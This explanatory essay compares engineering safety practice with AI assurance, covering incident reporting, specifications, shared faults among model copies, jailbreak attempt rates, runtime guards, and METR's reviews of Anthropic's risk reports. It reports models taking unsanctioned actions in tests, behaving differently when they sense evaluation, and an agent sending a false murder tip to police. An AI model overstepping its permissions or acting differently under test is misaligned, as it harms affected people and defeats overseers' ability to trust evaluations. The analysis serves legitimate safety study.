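Under Article 73, the provider investigates its own incident and reports to a national authority, which can then order measures. The 2026 amendment gives the EU's AI Office stronger powers over the companies it supervises. The office can inspect premises, demand access to systems, appoint outside experts and impose fines. Anthropic, like a provider under Article 73, investigated itself in the summer of 2026, while planning an independent review by METR. A reviewer invited by the company may be thorough but cannot compel testimony, which NIST can do after a building collapse.

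The duty to publish is narrower than the duty to report. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, naming the company and any penalty. Article 73 requires providers to report incidents to authorities, but not to publish the reports. From 2027, California will publish an anonymised yearly summary, which may reveal trends but will seldom contain enough detail for an engineer to find the same fault elsewhere.

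An AI Office decision binds only one company, as a vehicle recall does, but after the Northridge earthquake a code body withdrew the faulty connection for every engineer who used its code. AI regulators could do something similar through technical standards, though European standards bodies have so far published only one such standard. Anthropic could set conditions for its testing partners, but could only "encourage other AI labs" to carry out similar reviews. OpenAI's decision applied to one model, and a competitor could still have released a model that had failed the same tests.

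## Whether engineering practice carries over to general-purpose AI

People who work on AI safety disagree about how much they can borrow from engineering. They argue mostly about general-purpose models, which answer questions, write software and operate websites, rather than models that predict a single quantity, such as a beam's strength. Some who doubt that engineering methods will work for general-purpose models also think that weaker methods would not be enough.

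### The case for borrowing

Joshua Achiam, who has led mission alignment at OpenAI, wrote in 2021 that rejecting other fields' safety practices was "one of the dumbest mistakes" a group of very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he called for a written specification, hundreds of pages long, that would set out how a model should behave in each area of use and how much error is acceptable. Both remarks appear in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an online essay whose author disagrees with him. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.)

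AI companies now do part of what Achiam wanted. A commenter on the essay says that much of the safety work on current chatbots is writing a giant document on how the model should respond to, for example, requests for medical advice or a biological weapon. But a code committee would also need the other part, a definition of how much error is acceptable. Without it, nobody can say whether a model that follows the document 98% of the time is good enough.

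In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer argues that AI companies should sort their risks by likelihood and severity, as refineries do, and state the risk that remains after all precautions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about AI smarter than people, published the piece in December 2025. A well-run refinery accepts, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that any single source of risk will kill someone. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published a comparable figure.

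The engineer uses 5% to 10% as the probability of human extinction caused by AI, based on the median answers in a 2023 survey of AI experts. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. The survey's lower figure, 5%, is nearly 17,000 times that threshold.

The engineer concedes that the comparison is loose, since the survey covers a whole field and not one project in one year. A more serious weakness is that code writers could compare their notional probabilities with those of buildings that had stood for decades, while no such record exists for superintelligent systems. The engineer agrees that traditional risk assessment mostly fails here, and concludes that nobody should build such a system until people know how to do it safely. That conclusion doesn't depend on an accurate estimate,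 because even if 5% were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be well above Compton's limit.

The designers of aircraft and nuclear plants also plan for events that are very unlikely and very harmful, and developers of powerful AI could do the same. Structural engineers have found that calculated probabilities are least reliable for those events. The British rule that followed the Ronan Point collapse is a better model because it doesn't require calculating a probability.

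### Missing specifications and missing theories

The essay's author worked from 2015 to 2021 as a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a probe that flies through the Sun's corona. They knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions, and they had a theory that predicted its performance from the tolerances of its parts. They designed tests to produce many measurements they could compare with the theory, since a mismatch would reveal something the theory had left out.

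According to the physicist, this fails for an AI that could found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody in 1994 could have written a specification for running a cloud-computing business, because nobody had invented that kind of business yet. Such an AI would be valuable for doing things that its owners could not have described in advance.

One reply is that a specification need only list what the AI must not do. The physicist answers that a capable AI would find loopholes in any list it followed to the letter. If developers could make it follow the spirit of the list, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages. That argument treats the specification only as an instruction to the model, but testers need it too. Engineers use a limit on sag to decide which beams to reject, even though the limit doesn't make a beam stiffer. Two testers working from "Don't do bad things" would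 disagree about many cases. Another commenter points to the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's methods, in which engineers specify the unwanted outcomes and the conditions that could lead to them, without prescribing everything a system does.

The lack of a theory is the more serious objection, because a developer who can't test a model in the conditions of use has to extrapolate, and extrapolation depends on understanding. The Canadian shear rules, which are based on a theory of how cracks carry force, worked for the 4-metre Toronto strip, while the American formula, which was fitted to shallow beams, did not. Nobody has a comparably good theory of how a language model will behave in a new situation.

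The physicist still considers engineering relevant. An AI that could seize power irreversibly would have to behave well the first time it had the chance, just as the solar probe's sensor had to work the first time it entered the corona. The essay calls the engineers' practices "the bare minimum" for such a task and criticises AI companies for lacking the culture and the time to follow them. So Achiam and the physicist both want engineering standards, but differ mainly over whether writing a long specification now is a step towards meeting them.

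Bloomfield and Rushby, who have spent decades on the safety of critical software, locate the gap more precisely in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). They describe the eight steps engineers follow to develop an aircraft's flight controls.

| Step | What engineers do | Obstacle with a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Describe the surroundings, set requirements, look for hazards, write safety requirements and check that they cover the hazards | The developer doesn't know where customers will use the model |
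| 6 and 7 | Specify how the system works and verify that it meets the safety requirements | Nobody understands in detail how a learned model works |
| 8 | Argue from all the evidence that the system is safe enough | The argument inherits every gap above |

They report that no failure in step 7 has caused a modern aircraft accident. The failures have come from step 5, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the requirements did not cover the failure of a single sensor. AI companies put much of their effort into testing the model itself, and more of that testing would not fix a hazard that nobody listed.

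US regulators certify whole aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software on its own. A steel mill doesn't know which building its beams will go into, much as a model's developer doesn't know which applications will use the model. The mill can still certify a yield stress, because it means the same thing in every beam and engineers can use it to calculate strength. A language model has no known equivalent, and Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests showed that a margin can fail on one task and hold on another. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want developers to work through the hazards of representative applications with the companies that build those applications.

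They also warn that everyday methods don't scale up to critical systems, which may be allowed only one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of thumb used for Utah's prescriptions, demonstrating that rate through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy of a model. A million copies could do it in four months. That would be strong evidence if the developer left the model unchanged throughout, somebody noticed every failure, and the copies met as wide a range of situations as future users will present.

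### Failures that copies share

If one steel beam turns out weaker than predicted, that gives little reason to expect the same of a beam from another mill. But copies of one AI model have identical faults, so an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the rest.

This matters most when one copy checks another. Suppose a copy misses 1% of errors, and half of those misses come from cases that mislead every copy.

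| Copies checking each answer | Errors missed if copies fail independently | Errors missed if half the misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 200 |

With shared faults, the second copy only halves the misses and the third adds almost nothing. One commenter on the physicist's essay hopes to align a data centre full of AIs the way people build reliable institutions out of unreliable members. The table shows that this depends on how far the AIs share faults. A developer can use a different model as the checker, and Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that such diversity improves reliability. But they say it is very hard to work out by how much, because nobody can assume that the failures are independent.

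Buildings share faults too. The old shear formula overestimated the strength of every deep slab designed with it, and the steel connection used before 1994 was weak in buildings across Los Angeles. But a weak slab fails only when its own load is high, so except in an earthquake or a great storm, a bad formula causes failures one at a time, and a committee may have decades to notice. A new kind of prompt can reach every copy of a model on the same day. Software is far easier to repair, because a developer can replace the model everywhere with one update, whereas Santa Monica gave owners of steel-frame buildings 20 years to make repairs. Updates can also spread faults, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed computers around the world in 2024.

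### Opponents who adapt

People who want a model to break its rules look for its weaknesses and can try again after each refusal, whereas wind doesn't search a building for its weakest joint. If an attempt succeeds 1 time in 740, the failure rate for a β of 3.0, someone who makes 2,200 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. At the Eurocode's stricter target of 3.8, the same chance would take 41,000 attempts, which a script can easily make. Both figures are too high for attackers who learn from failed attempts instead of guessing at random. Once one attacker finds a prompt that works, others can reuse it.

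A safety factor protects against chance, so it is the wrong tool against deliberate attempts to trick a model. The physicist distinguishes reliability, doing a known task correctly in known conditions, from robustness, coping with unfamiliar ones. Language models may reach 99.99% reliability, but by the physicist's account, nobody had yet made one that users could not trick into breaking its rules, despite years of work.

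Engineers do have ways to design against deliberate attack. Designers of nuclear plants define a "design basis threat", the worst attack that the plant must withstand, and design for it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the same for AI but doubt that anyone could list enough threats, because a model can be attacked in so many ways. They put more trust in guards, which are simple, separate programs that check what a system does while it runs. A guard works best where checking an action is easier than choosing it. An operator can also remove a system's ability to take a harmful action. An assistant with no access to a bank account can't make a fraudulent payment, whatever an attacker types. Like the Ronan Point rule, this protection doesn't depend on predicting the cause. It also has a similar drawback, because the assistant can't make legitimate payments either.

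### Models that behave differently under test

Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. MIRI's engineer is alarmed that AI training can turn evident failures into hidden ones. If developers train a model until it passes a test for deception, it may have become honest or only better at passing the test.

A refinery can look for hidden failures by operating its emergency valves on a schedule, because a valve moves the same way in a drill as in a fire. A beam also behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a building. A language model, however, may pick up signs that it is being tested and act differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This can bias test results in either direction. The models that Hsu and Arnesen compared behaved worse in tests than in use, but if a model behaved better in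 tests, its results would be unsafe to rely on. Running more tests of the same kind does not remove the bias, because it only measures the test behaviour more precisely.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute. Newer models did better. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). An improvement from training should carry over to real use, but one from test awareness may not.

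Evidence from real use avoids this problem, at least for visible faults. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but thought the tests might have been weakened by evaluation awareness, the model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. METR would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Writers of structural codes rely on the same kind of evidence, but they have decades of it. Weeks of ordinary use reveal little about hidden failures that appear only in rare circumstances.

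### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses, among other things, the risk that its models cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developer didn't intend. It bases its argument on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise they are being tested more often than the company believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, points out that the overall risk rating rose from "very low" to "low". A rating in words is a step towards the residual risk that MIRI's engineer asked for, but nobody can compare it with 1 in 10,000 unless the word stands for a number.

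Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

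In structural terms, the reviewers accepted that the load was small, but not that anyone had shown the beam to be strong. A small load is a good enough reason to leave a building open today, but it won't remain one if the load grows, and developers are trying to increase that load by making models more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

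METR had much more access for its next assessment, which covered AI that speeds up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the redacted part, whereas anyone who doubts a resistance factor for shear can recalculate it from the published tests.

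Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give embedded outside evaluators access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses the social ties. The October review is some evidence of METR's independence, since a captured reviewer would probably not have called the report far from adequate. The objection about authority is stronger, because METR can only publish its opinion, whereas a building official can refuse a permit.

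### Narrow predictors and general-purpose agents

Most of these difficulties are much smaller for a narrow predictor. A model that predicts the strength of cellular beams has one output, which a laboratory can check by breaking a beam. The sepsis alarm is harder to check because treatment changes the outcome, but people agree on what it should predict.

No laboratory can check an agent's week of work on a software project in that way. People have to judge the result, and they may disagree or overlook a fault. Small errors also build up over a long task. One commenter on the physicist's essay proposes making a single step of a language model 99.99% reliable at certain narrow jobs. If any mistake ruins the task, an agent with that reliability succeeds about 90% of the time over 1,000 steps and about 37% over 10,000. Agents that catch their own mistakes will do better, but somebody also has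 to measure how well they catch them.

Whether engineering practice carries over depends more on the use than on the model. Bloomfield and Rushby expect companies to use general-purpose models for narrow jobs in place of custom software. Utah's acne pilot is narrow in this sense because a physician can mark each choice right or wrong, so the error rate can be measured.

But it covers only the assigned task. A beam can only carry load, so an engineer who has checked its limit states has checked nearly everything that matters for safety. An agent with internet access can also cause harm unrelated to its task, and a count of wrong prescriptions would not include harms like the false murder tip sent to the Philadelphia police.
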